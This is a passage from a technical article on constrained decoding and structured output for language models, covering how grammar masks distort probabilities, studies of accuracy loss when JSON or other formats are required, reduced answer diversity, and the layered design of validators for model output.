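Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, present SWYB, a decoder that calculates how many tokens each position needs to reach a valid ending and discards any token after which the known ending would no longer fit within the limit. On 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, all of its outputs satisfied their schemas. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 90% for Outlines, 89% for Guidance, 85% for XGrammar and 57% for the unconstrained model. SWYB took 3.96 seconds per output, compared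 with 1.57 for XGrammar.

However, a guaranteed ending can hide a problem. Suppose a model spends nearly all its tokens on reasoning about the Alder bridge. A decoder of this kind would make it end the record with something like `"answer_months": null, "citations": []}` before the tokens ran out. The record would be valid, but it would wrongly indicate that the documents don't contain the answer. A truncated record at least fails to parse, so the developer notices the problem.

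Truncation doesn't explain all the failures in that experiment. When Collura and colleagues raised the limit to as many as 4,096 tokens, the other engines' schema validity hardly improved, even where every output parsed. The remaining errors more likely come from rules the engines didn't enforce. Collura and colleagues attribute the errors to decoders that keep opening new structures, but an output that parses has closed all its structures.

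The mask can also cause endless whitespace, which OpenAI warns about in its JSON mode. llguidance's standard JSON grammar, like JSON itself, sets no limit on whitespace between elements. If the prompt never mentions JSON, the model may give most of its probability to ordinary prose. The mask blocks that prose, and a line break may then be the most likely token left. Adding a line break doesn't change the position in the grammar, so the same thing can happen at each following step. A grammar that allows at most one space between elements prevents this repetition. Describing the format in the prompt makes it less likely, and XGrammar's documentation recommends doing so in any case.

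When an engine doesn't support a schema rule, it can refuse the schema or ignore the rule. Geng and colleagues tested this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules. XGrammar had compile errors in 3 categories but let through invalid documents in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 and let through invalid documents in 1. Refusing is inconvenient, but the developer finds out immediately. If the engine ignores a rule, the developer may believe the engine enforces it when compliance depends on the model.

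An engine can also be too strict and block valid output. The company .txt, which sells a competing engine, calls this a silent error because the result still looks valid. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a constraint for TypeScript code that wrongly rejects calls to functions defined later in the program. When a model was about to write such a call, the mask forced it to write unlikely text instead, sometimes until it reached the token or time limit. On one benchmark at low temperature, 6.4% of Gemma-2-2B's programs hit one of these limits, against 0.1% without the constraint.

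JSON engines may have the same problem. *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning texts into JSON, found that XGrammar could compile 798 of 851 test schemas. Using XGrammar raised the share of schema-valid outputs from 92.1% to 95.2% for a model not trained for the task, but lowered it by four points for a model that was. A mask that matched the schema exactly could make output invalid only by causing truncation, so the engine's grammar probably differed from the schema somewhere.

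### How masking distorts probabilities

Even a perfect mask changes how likely the valid outputs are relative to each other. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example adapted from earlier work. A model writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 17 of them, namely 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1.

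The model has no preference among the 17 valid strings. If we keep its probabilities and simply exclude the invalid strings, each valid one gets

(1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17, or about 5.9%.

Masking gives a different result. Both digits are legal at the first step, so the mask removes nothing and the model writes 0 half the time. After a first 0, every later digit must also be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2. The strings beginning with 1 share the other half equally, at 1/32 each, or about 3.1%. The mask only checks that a first digit of 0 can still lead to a valid string, and doesn't account for 15 of the 16 strings beginning with 0 being invalid.

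Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, give an example closer to real use. A shop's model must recommend a product from a fixed list. Its most likely answer is "soccer shoes", but the list has only "soccer gloves", "used soccer shoes" and "used shirts". Without a mask, the probability of "soccer gloves" is 0.06 and that of "used soccer shoes" is 0.324. With a mask, the model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and then has to finish with "gloves". An enum of product names in a schema could cause the same problem.

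### Why no valid output loses probability

Compared with generating freely, though, masking never makes a valid output less likely. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the valid output y without a mask. At step t on the way to y, let Zₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. Renormalising divides the probability of the chosen token by Zₜ, so over n steps the probability with the mask is

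q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Each Zₜ is at most 1, and therefore q(y) ≥ p(y).

For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so its probability rises from 1/32 to (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For 10110, every Z is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. If 10110 is the right answer, the mask is therefore no more or less likely to produce it than one unconstrained attempt. Generating without the mask and starting over after every invalid string would give 10110 a probability of 1/17, and would take 32/17, or about 1.9, attempts on average.

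Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, apply this inequality to correct answers. With the correct answer as y, masking can't lower expected accuracy, and it raises accuracy whenever it removes a token with positive probability on the way to that answer. If it removes nothing there, accuracy stays the same. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The prompt and the expected format are the same with and without the mask. If a developer also rewrites the prompt to ask for JSON, the inequality doesn't cover the effect of the new prompt.
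- The reasoning before the answer is the same in both cases. A mask that also restricts the reasoning could lead the model to a different answer, for better or worse.
- The grammar allows the correct answer. An engine that is too strict can break this assumption.
- An answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. If a person or a lenient program would have accepted "three months", masking could replace a usable answer with a wrong number.

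Within these limits, the inequality helps answer the claim that masking itself makes models less accurate, and experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on eleven open models mostly agree with the inequality. But it applies to every valid output, including wrong ones, so the probability removed from invalid outputs may go to the correct answer, to wrong answers or to both.

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the mask can't change the output if the unmasked output already fits the grammar. The most probable first token is legal, and it stays the most probable when the mask removes others. The text so far is then the same as without the mask, so the same argument applies to every later token. The output must fit the engine's grammar, which can be stricter than the schema. If the model would have written `answer_months` before `reasoning`, its record would satisfy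 the schema, but an engine with a fixed field order would still change it.

The inequality also limits the distortion. Let V be the probability that a free output is valid. If we discarded the invalid outputs, a valid output y would have probability p(y)/V. Masking gives it at least p(y), which is V times that probability. If a model already follows the format 99% of the time, masking therefore lowers the probability of any valid output by at most 1% relative to p(y)/V. In the binary example, V is 17/32, and the strings that begin with 1 lose almost half of the probability they would have if invalid outputs were discarded.

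The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is therefore at most ln(1/V). Ye and colleagues prove that for any V, the divergence is about that large for some models and sets of valid outputs. They call the bias universal, but they prove only how large it can get, not how large it usually is.

### Correcting the distortion, and what it costs

Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to produce valid outputs with the same probabilities as if we sampled freely from the model and discarded the invalid ones. In principle, the decoder can do this by multiplying the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would end with a valid output. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the correct probabilities for the first digit, 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1. For a real model and grammar, calculating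 this chance would mean summing over all possible continuations, so the methods estimate it or work around it.

ASAp, the original method from 2024, records the dead ends it reaches and makes them less likely in later samples. It approaches the target distribution only after many samples. Özgü and colleagues ran it for 100 samples on each of 14 small grammars, and on 11 of them its output distribution was further from the target than that of plain masking. It also took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. With a full grammar for the database language SQL, one output took about 84 minutes.

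Ye and colleagues' method, DISC, corrects whole outputs instead. It generates an output with the mask and accepts it with probability Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ, or else tries again. It would accept 00000 only one time in 16 and always accept the other valid strings, which makes all 17 equally likely. Without a limit on attempts, DISC needs 1/V attempts on average, the same number as generating freely and discarding invalid outputs. If only 1% of free outputs are valid, that is 100 attempts. With a limit, DISC always has valid candidates to choose from, which free generation may not, but the correction is only approximate.

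Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid repeating this extra work for every output. SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, uses a small separate model to estimate the chance of a valid ending. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 free outputs, note which are valid, and train the small model to predict validity from the engine's position and the next token. Training takes at most five minutes. The simpler of two full versions was closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, which was faster than masking, probably because its outputs were shorter. Results on four SQL queries were mixed. In a small pilot, CARS, another 2026 method, rejected 44 to 62% of its attempts and took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output.

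SHIM has to learn each grammar separately for each language model. That makes sense when a company uses one grammar for thousands of requests, but not when the schema changes with every request.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself. During training, the model generates several outputs under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and needs no correct answers as examples. Afterwards, decoding takes no more computation than ordinary masking, but each task needs its own training run. The goal is also different, because the trained model produces high-scoring outputs more often and no longer follows the original probabilities.

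For a format like the bridge record, a correction would rarely be worthwhile. A model given a clear description of the format will usually follow it, so V is close to 1 and there is little distortion to remove. Corrections matter more when the grammar excludes most of what the model would otherwise write, as with a fixed product list or an unusual programming language, and when the developer samples many outputs and needs their frequencies to match the model's probabilities. Even a perfect correction only restores the model's relative probabilities among the valid outputs, so if the model assigns 5 months a higher probability than 3, it will still do so afterwards.

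## Whether a required format makes answers worse

Models can be less accurate when they must answer in a required format than when they answer freely. Researchers have measured losses from nothing to more than 50 points, sometimes with opposite results for the same model. Most of the largest losses occur when the format leaves too little room for reasoning, because the schema has no field for it or the response reaches its token limit. With a short schema that includes a reasoning field, several recent commercial models lose little or nothing, while open models with up to 32 billion parameters still tend to lose a few points on hard problems.

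Both the request in the prompt and the mask that enforces the format can affect accuracy, so the cost has two parts:

free − enforced = (free − requested) + (requested − enforced),

where each term is the accuracy under that condition. The first bracket is the cost of the request and the second is the cost of the mask. Either can be negative, which means that accuracy improved.

### The 2024 dispute

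In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that models reasoned significantly worse when required to use formats such as JSON and XML. They compared JSON mode, format instructions in the prompt, and free answers that a model converted to the format afterwards. The converted answers were nearly as accurate as the free ones. Strict formats sometimes helped on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, did much better at medical diagnosis in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggested that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in choosing one.

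*Say What You Mean*, a reply by Kurt published by the engine vendor .txt, examines the prompts behind the largest loss, which was on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of four names. Llama-3-8B solved about 70% of these puzzles in free text but fewer than 10% in JSON mode. Kurt found that the recorded JSON prompt contained an instruction to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. The free-text prompt included a description of its format.

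Kurt reran the puzzle task with a prompt that showed the JSON fields and a solved example. Llama-3-8B then scored 73% without a mask and 77% with one. On two other tasks, the mask raised accuracy by 1 and 3 points. These gains are small, and the 4-point gain on 150 puzzles is only six answers. But the rerun makes it very likely that the bad prompt caused the original score of under 10%.

The comparison between 73% and 77% measures only the effect of the mask, not whether asking for a format is harmless, because the 73% comes from a prompt that already asks for JSON. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post that reviewed the dispute, found Kurt's case compelling for Llama-3-8B but, as its title indicates, didn't conclude that formats are always harmless.

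### Separating the request from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the format request and the mask separately. Six open models and four commercial ones answered competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The formats had just one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. For the open models, a prompt with the format's grammar and two examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to change it.

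Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. Verma tested three open models on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds each. Asking for JSON improved accuracy in two models, while the mask lowered it in all three. The table gives the accuracy in both studies. The figures for Lee and colleagues are averages over several versions of the prompt, so they differ slightly from the 3.9 points above.

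| Study and model | Free | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open models | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting a format can lower accuracy by changing how much the model reasons. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-text ones. When asked for a format, models gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. This happened least often when the two outputs were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time when their lengths differed most. Some of these answers would have changed even without a format request, because the researchers sampled one answer per question at temperature 1. GSM8K problems are easier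 and need fewer steps, which may be why Verma found that requesting a format did so little harm.

The mask lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but some losses were much larger. On maths problems, the JSON mask lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 5.9 points, Qwen3-8B's by 6.5 and SmolLM3-3B's by 10.9, while two of the other three models lost nothing. The XML mask lowered the maths scores of five of the six models by 4 to 8 points. One possible cause is that the grammars rule out ordinary mathematical notation. The XML grammar bans < and > inside the reasoning and the answer, so a model can't write an inequality there. JSON requires backslashes to be doubled, so a JSON mask blocks `\sqrt` as models usually write it. Both grammars are overly strict in the way the previous section describes.

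Nguyen and colleagues found that masking generally improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Their result differs from that of Lee and colleagues partly because of the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if code couldn't extract it from the expected format, while Lee and colleagues accepted a correct answer even in a broken format. Under the lenient rule, repairing the format can't raise the score, but any damage the mask does to the reasoning still lowers it. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. The strict rule is more realistic for a company whose software rejects invalid records, but the lenient rule is better for finding out whether the model still solves the problem.

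Nguyen and colleagues report the largest gains, up to 17.4%, from rules about the answer itself. For the puzzle with four names, they required exactly four letters. Such rules only work when the task determines the form of the answer in advance.

The 25-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B still needs explaining. Verma's chapter says the constraint was a JSON grammar but doesn't include the grammar itself. In Le's experiments with field names, the same model scored about 80% on GSM8K under an enforced schema that had a reasoning field. The most likely explanation is that Verma's grammar left no room for reasoning, or that it blocked calculations the model would have written before the JSON. In either case the loss did arise in the decoder, as Verma says, but a different grammar could probably have avoided most of it.

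Asking for a format did not lower the average accuracy of three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested. Averaged over tasks and formats, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, but fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5-nano. Grok and GPT-5.4-nano gained mostly on the logic puzzles, where the reasoning field seemed to make them work through the clues more carefully.

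Enforced JSON was also harmless for those three, but enforced XML cut GPT-5.4-nano's maths accuracy by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it on enforced JSON but not on other grammars.

A required format can also make open-ended writing worse. When five models had to write essays and similar texts in LaTeX, an LLM judge rated the quality 5 to 16 points lower than in free text. Removing the LaTeX commands before grading hardly changed the scores, so the markup alone doesn't explain the lower ratings.

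### The same model with a larger schema and a lower limit

Lee and colleagues found that a required format did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that it lowered them by 36 points on hard maths problems. Fan used a much larger schema, with 1,774 characters of instructions and fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Fan also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, compared with 8,192 in Lee and colleagues' study. The table gives Haiku's results on 100 problems, averaged over three runs.

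| Format | Token limit | Accuracy | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| Large JSON schema | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| Large JSON schema | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| Large JSON schema | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

At the lowest limit, 45 of the 49 truncated responses were wrong, and these made up nearly all of Haiku's errors. Haiku scored 90.3% with a light schema of one reasoning field and an answer, and 86.0% with free text in the same batch. The two studies therefore agree when their schemas are similar.

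Token limits can distort results even when no format is required. In Verma's book, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024. A token limit also distorted the first free-text baseline in Verma's format experiment, where Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% because thinking was switched on and used up the tokens before the model reached an answer.

Fan wrote a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the amount of content. Haiku scored 80.7% with it, 28 points more than with JSON at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where half the JSON responses were incomplete. Fan attributes the gap to the format itself, but at 8,192 tokens JSON scored 84.0%, slightly more than the prose. Although Fan reports no prose result at the higher limit, there is little sign that JSON itself hurt Haiku.

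For GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, the large schema lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 34.3% even though no response reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit made almost no difference. The model scored 53.7% with the prose prompt, so about 9 of the 28 points lost came from the extra content and 19 from the JSON. Its JSON responses averaged 852 tokens and its free ones 752, so the drop wasn't simply due to writing less.

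Scores fell further as the schema grew. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with one reasoning field, 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full schema. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields competes with the reasoning, and that weaker models have less capacity to spare. The results fit this explanation, but the larger schemas also had longer instructions and split the reasoning into more pieces, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

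Stronger models seemed to cope better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with the large schema and 89.3% in free text. But when Fan repeated a run in which Sonnet had scored 93% with that schema, it scored only 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. If so, the amount of accuracy a hosted model loses to a required format can change even when the developer changes nothing. Otherwise, the original finding that the schema didn't reduce Sonnet's accuracy is unreliable.

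Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when a format was required. This net loss of seven problems could be due to chance (p = 0.09). On the much easier GSM8K problems, Fan found no significant drop in accuracy from the required format for any of the four models tested.

Accuracy fell much more when the format left no place for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text and 17.0% with a schema that had only an answer field, but 58.7% once the schema had a reasoning field. The two Claude models were no less accurate with the answer-only schema, perhaps because they wrote their reasoning outside the JSON, which no mask prevented. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to call a tool reduced its accuracy from 60% to 10%, because it filled in the tool's inputs without first working out the problem. Developers who use forced tool calls to obtain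 records should therefore check that the model has somewhere to reason first.

### When small models return valid but wrong answers

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, covering arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that contained only the answer.

| Result | Requested | Enforced |
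|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and schema-valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program that accepts only valid records would have received almost the same number of correct answers with or without the mask. But for each correct answer, it would have received about four wrong ones without the mask and about eight with it, because the mask turned outputs that the program would have rejected into valid records with wrong answers.

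The models also gave fewer correct answers with the mask. In the arithmetic problems, 32.2% of the outputs without a mask had the right answer, but only 3.3% were both right and valid. Enforcing the schema raised that share to 5.3%. Many of the invalid outputs may have contained calculations, which the answer-only schema didn't allow. But SmolLM2-1.7B did better with the mask, because it often failed to write valid JSON without one. Accuracy still fell in a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 39.0% to 23.7%.

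In Ray's second, more puzzling experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests such as "Schedule a 30 minute meeting" into calendar entries. Every output was schema-valid with or without the mask, but the mask lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong entries under the mask, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as a 180-minute meeting when the request was for 30 minutes.

As the previous section explains, a mask that matches the schema can't cause this by itself. If everything else had been the same, the masked run should also have scored about 91.5%. Verma's tests of tool calling fit this pattern: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

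Something else must therefore have differed between Ray's two runs. There are three main possibilities:

- The engine's grammar may have been stricter than the schema, for example about spacing or the order of the fields. The request mentions the duration first, while the schema lists it fourth, right after the start time. An engine that followed the schema's order could have made the model write the entry in an unfamiliar sequence.
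- The prompts may have differed. The published prompt names the tool but not the input fields, such as `start_time` and `duration_minutes`, and the schema allows no other names. A model this small could hardly have guessed them all correctly 200 times, so the run without the mask probably had more information than the published prompt contains.
- The sampling settings may have differed. Ray doesn't report them.

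Running the 91.5% outputs through the engine's grammar would narrow down the cause. If the grammar rejects them, it is too strict; otherwise, the cause is in the prompt, the settings or some other part of the software. The experiment shows that a system can return only valid records and still get half of them wrong, but it doesn't show that masking was responsible.

### Reason first, format later

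Most remedies let the model reason in free text and put only the result into the required format. They differ in how completely they separate the reasoning from the formatting and in the resources they use.

| Method | How it works | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field | The schema has a text field before the answer | the tokens for the reasoning |
| Two passes | The model answers freely, then a second call converts the answer | another call and up to about twice the tokens |
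| Switch within a response | The model writes freely until a trigger turns on the mask | usually a few tokens |
| Separate thinking | The model thinks in unconstrained text before its visible answer | the thinking tokens |

A reasoning field is the simplest of these, and it should be enough for an easy task like the bridge record. In Ray's smaller test of four models, adding a reasoning field to an enforced schema raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%. But the format's rules still apply inside the field, and the open models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy even though every format included such a field.

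Having the model answer first and convert the answer to the required format in a second call recovered more of the lost accuracy. In that study, this was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 2. Fan got similar results from a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem first and then write the JSON. With the large schema, this prompt raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% in free text. Some of Haiku's gain probably came from fewer answers being cut off.

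The second pass can also do more than convert. Qwen3-8B's converted answers to the science questions were on average 7 points more accurate than its free answers. Pure reformatting can't correct a wrong answer, so the second pass must have finished or corrected some answers, or made correct ones easier for the scoring code to find. The same problem affects a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, in which two passes beat a reasoning field by 2 to 24 points for five of six small models. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, did all the conversions and may have fixed errors.

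Conversion can also introduce errors. When Qwen3-8B converted its puzzle answers to LaTeX with only a grammar as guidance, accuracy was 36 points lower than for its free answers. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the second call a simple target format and checking that the answer it returns also appears in the free text.

In one version of Ray's calendar experiment, code packaged the answers afterwards by rewriting the valid JSON from the run without a mask. This version kept the full 91.5%, but it adds no support for late formatting, because the model did nothing new and the result was certain in advance.

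Nguyen and colleagues also describe a switch within a single response. The model reasons freely until it generates the end token, which the decoding software intercepts before turning on the mask. The model then writes the JSON answer with its reasoning still in context. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens, while two passes nearly doubled the token count. The method requires a decoding engine that supports the switch and a sensible limit on the free reasoning. The example configuration set the limit at 600 tokens, but a harder problem could need more.

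Thinking separately before answering removed most of the loss from requiring a format in the open models that Lee and colleagues tested. With thinking, the average difference between free and formatted answers was between −3 and +8 points for each model and task. Formatted answers scored an average of 9.2 points higher with thinking than without it, but part of that gain is the ordinary benefit of thinking.

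Thinking made formatted answers significantly worse in 11 of 72 comparisons, mostly on the logic puzzles. On those puzzles, OLMo 3 7B's free-text score also fell from 69.3% to 51.7% when thinking was on, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens. On the AIME problems, requiring a format lowered Claude Opus 4.7's measured score by 5.3 points without thinking and 2.3 points with it, though neither drop is clearly different from zero.

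To find out which method a task needs, a developer can run the same examples with no required format, with the format requested in the prompt, and with the format enforced, comparing accuracy and counting how many responses hit the token limit. If many do, the developer should first raise the limit or shorten the schema. If accuracy drops when the format is only requested, the model probably needs a separate place to reason. If it drops only when the format is enforced, the developer should check what the grammar forbids.

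### Less varied answers

When a request has many acceptable answers, a required format can change which one a model gives without making the answer wrong. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times each. One version asked for a single word, and another asked for JSON with a single field but did not enforce that format.

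The models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% of the time in JSON when asked to pick a word. The number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer was the same in both formats in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly led the models to give already popular answers more often.

Parikh measured this with surprisal, which is lower for more common answers. If a share p of the other models' answers match a given answer, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits, with a small adjustment for answers no other model gave. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON, which corresponds to a typical share rising from about 29% to 33%.

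The average change was modest, and only six models individually changed significantly, all towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had given some of the most unusual answers, changed the most, falling from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. Mainly the differences between models shrank, while each model's repeated answers remained nearly as varied as before.

A few choices changed completely. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a color in plain text but did so every time in JSON.

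XML had about the same effect as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the 31 prompts. Putting answers in square brackets made them slightly more varied. Parikh's main explanation is that developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when they call tools, and that this training favors conventional answers. The study used only one wording per format, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

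Enforcing the schema added almost nothing to the loss of variety caused by asking for JSON. In the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the provider also enforced the schema. A better decoder would therefore do little to restore variety.

This matters when a company uses models to brainstorm product names, simulate survey respondents or recommend books, especially when it combines several models to get a wider range of answers. It doesn't matter for the bridge record, where only one number is right. Collecting the answers in free text and converting them afterwards might keep more of the range of answers, but Parikh didn't test it.

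## How validators catch format violations

A validator for the bridge record can first parse the model's text into data, then check the data against the schema, and then apply rules that involve several fields. The order matters because a program can't compare two dates in a record that doesn't parse.

Suppose the developer adds two fields to the schema, `closed_on` and `reopened_on`, for the rules to compare. Each holds a date such as "1998-03-03", or null if the documents don't give one.

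```
validate(response, documents):

  PARSE
    reject unless the model finished its response normally
    text = response without surrounding spaces
    if a single code fence encloses all of text, remove the fence
    record = parse text as JSON
    reject if parsing fails or any object repeats a key

  SCHEMA
    reject if record breaks the schema (convert no types)

  RULES
    reject if answer_months is null and citations is not empty
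    reject if answer_months is a number and citations is empty
    reject if a given date does not exist in the calendar
    if both dates are given:
        reject if reopened_on is before closed_on
        reject if months_between(closed_on, reopened_on) differs from answer_months
    reject if any source_id is not among the documents

  accept
```

Here `months_between` counts whole months. It multiplies the difference in years by twelve, adds the difference in months, and subtracts one if the reopening date falls earlier in the month than the closing date. From 3 March to 3 June 1998, it gives 3.

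Two of the rules overlap with the schema but catch errors it can miss. The schema can declare that a field holds a date, but many validators accept "1998-02-31" unless the developer turns on the date check. The enum limits `source_id`, but a developer might reuse one schema with the labels D1 to D10 for every request. The last rule then catches a citation of D7 when the request had only two documents.

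The table shows what happens to the faulty records from the first section, along with some new ones.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Code fence around a good record | accepted, after removing the fence |
| Response cut off inside the last quote | rejected when parsing |
| `answer_months` appears twice, as 30 and then as 3 | rejected when parsing |
| `"answer_months": "3"` | rejected by the schema |
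| `"source_id": "D3"` | rejected by the schema |
| Correct dates but 30 months | rejected by the rules |
| The two dates swapped | rejected by the rules |
| June misread as August, and 5 months | accepted |
| Altered quote | accepted, unless the developer adds a quote search |
| Genuine quote from D2 | accepted |
| Reasoning that did not produce the answer | accepted |

The answer of 30 months passed the earlier checks but now fails, because the model has to supply the dates and code can subtract them. The developer could drop `answer_months` and calculate it from the dates, but D2 gives only a duration for the Birch bridge, so a question about that bridge needs the field. A rule that required dates with every answer would reject the correct answer of 5 months. The rule above therefore applies only when both dates are present, so a model can still return 30 months, leave the dates null, and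 pass.

The record with August passes because its fields agree with each other. None of these rules compares the dates with D1.

### Fences, repeated keys, conversions and truncation

Removing a code fence is safe when it encloses the whole response. Searching the response for anything that looks like JSON is riskier. If a response contains a draft record that mistakenly has 5 months, followed by a corrected record, a program that takes the first object it finds will use the draft.

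Repeated keys are easy to miss because the JSON standard advises against them but doesn't forbid them. Python's standard parser keeps the last value, so if a record gives a number of months as 30 and then repeats the key with 3, the schema check runs only on the 3. If the next program reads the original text with a parser that keeps the first value, it will use 30 even though only 3 passed validation. Developers can prevent this by rejecting repeated keys or by passing on the parsed record instead of the original text.

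Silent type conversion can be harmless, as when Pydantic turns "3" into 3, but it can also change an answer's meaning. JavaScript's `Number` function turns null into 0, so "the documents don't give the answer" becomes "the bridge closed for zero months". In Python, a simple handwritten check that `answer_months` is an integer will accept `true`, because Python treats true and false as a kind of integer.

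A truncated record normally fails to parse, but some libraries repair broken JSON by adding the missing quotation marks and brackets. If the response stopped halfway through the last quote, the repaired record would fit the schema and even pass a quote search, since half of a genuine quote also occurs in the document. Any citations the model had yet to write would be missing, and nothing in the record would show it. Before parsing a response, the validator should therefore check whether it was cut off.

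### Why strict modes still need a validator

A strict mode prevents most of the errors that the parsing and schema layers check for. Exceptions include refusals, truncated responses, changed capitalization in enum values and violations of schema rules that an engine ignores.

Together, these exceptions can cause many failures. Singh and colleagues had providers enforce the schema on 115 questions about meeting transcripts and then validated the output. With enforcement, the pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, so truncation may explain many of the failures, though it doesn't obviously explain why enforcement made GPT-5.4 worse. Lee and colleagues ran open models with a limit of 8,192 tokens and still got valid output only 96.2% of the time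 with a JSON mask and 81.4% with a LaTeX mask.

Strict modes also don't replace the rules layer, because JSON Schema has no standard way to require that one date come after another or that a number equal the difference between two dates.

### Turning instructions about text into code

Many instructions concern free text, which has no fields to check. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, and built the IFEval benchmark from them. Its 541 prompts each combine a task, such as writing an essay, with one or more of these instructions. Each type is a template with its own checking function, whose inputs are the template's variable parts.

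| Instruction | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Use at least 400 words | counts the words and compares the total with 400 |
| Use no commas | searches for a comma |
| Put a title in double angle brackets | searches for text between `<<` and `>>` |
| End with an exact phrase | compares the end of the text with the phrase |
| Write the entire output in JSON | runs a parser |
| Write only in a given language | runs a language detector |

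The programmer who writes the function has to settle questions that the instruction leaves open, such as whether a word counter should treat "well-known" as one word or two, and how a sentence counter should handle the full stops in "Dr." and "p.m." Detecting a language is harder, because the program can only estimate it from the text.

Instructions can also conflict, as when a prompt asks for five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words, which is hardly a fair test. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to find illogical combinations of instructions and to vary the wording, then edited the prompts by hand.

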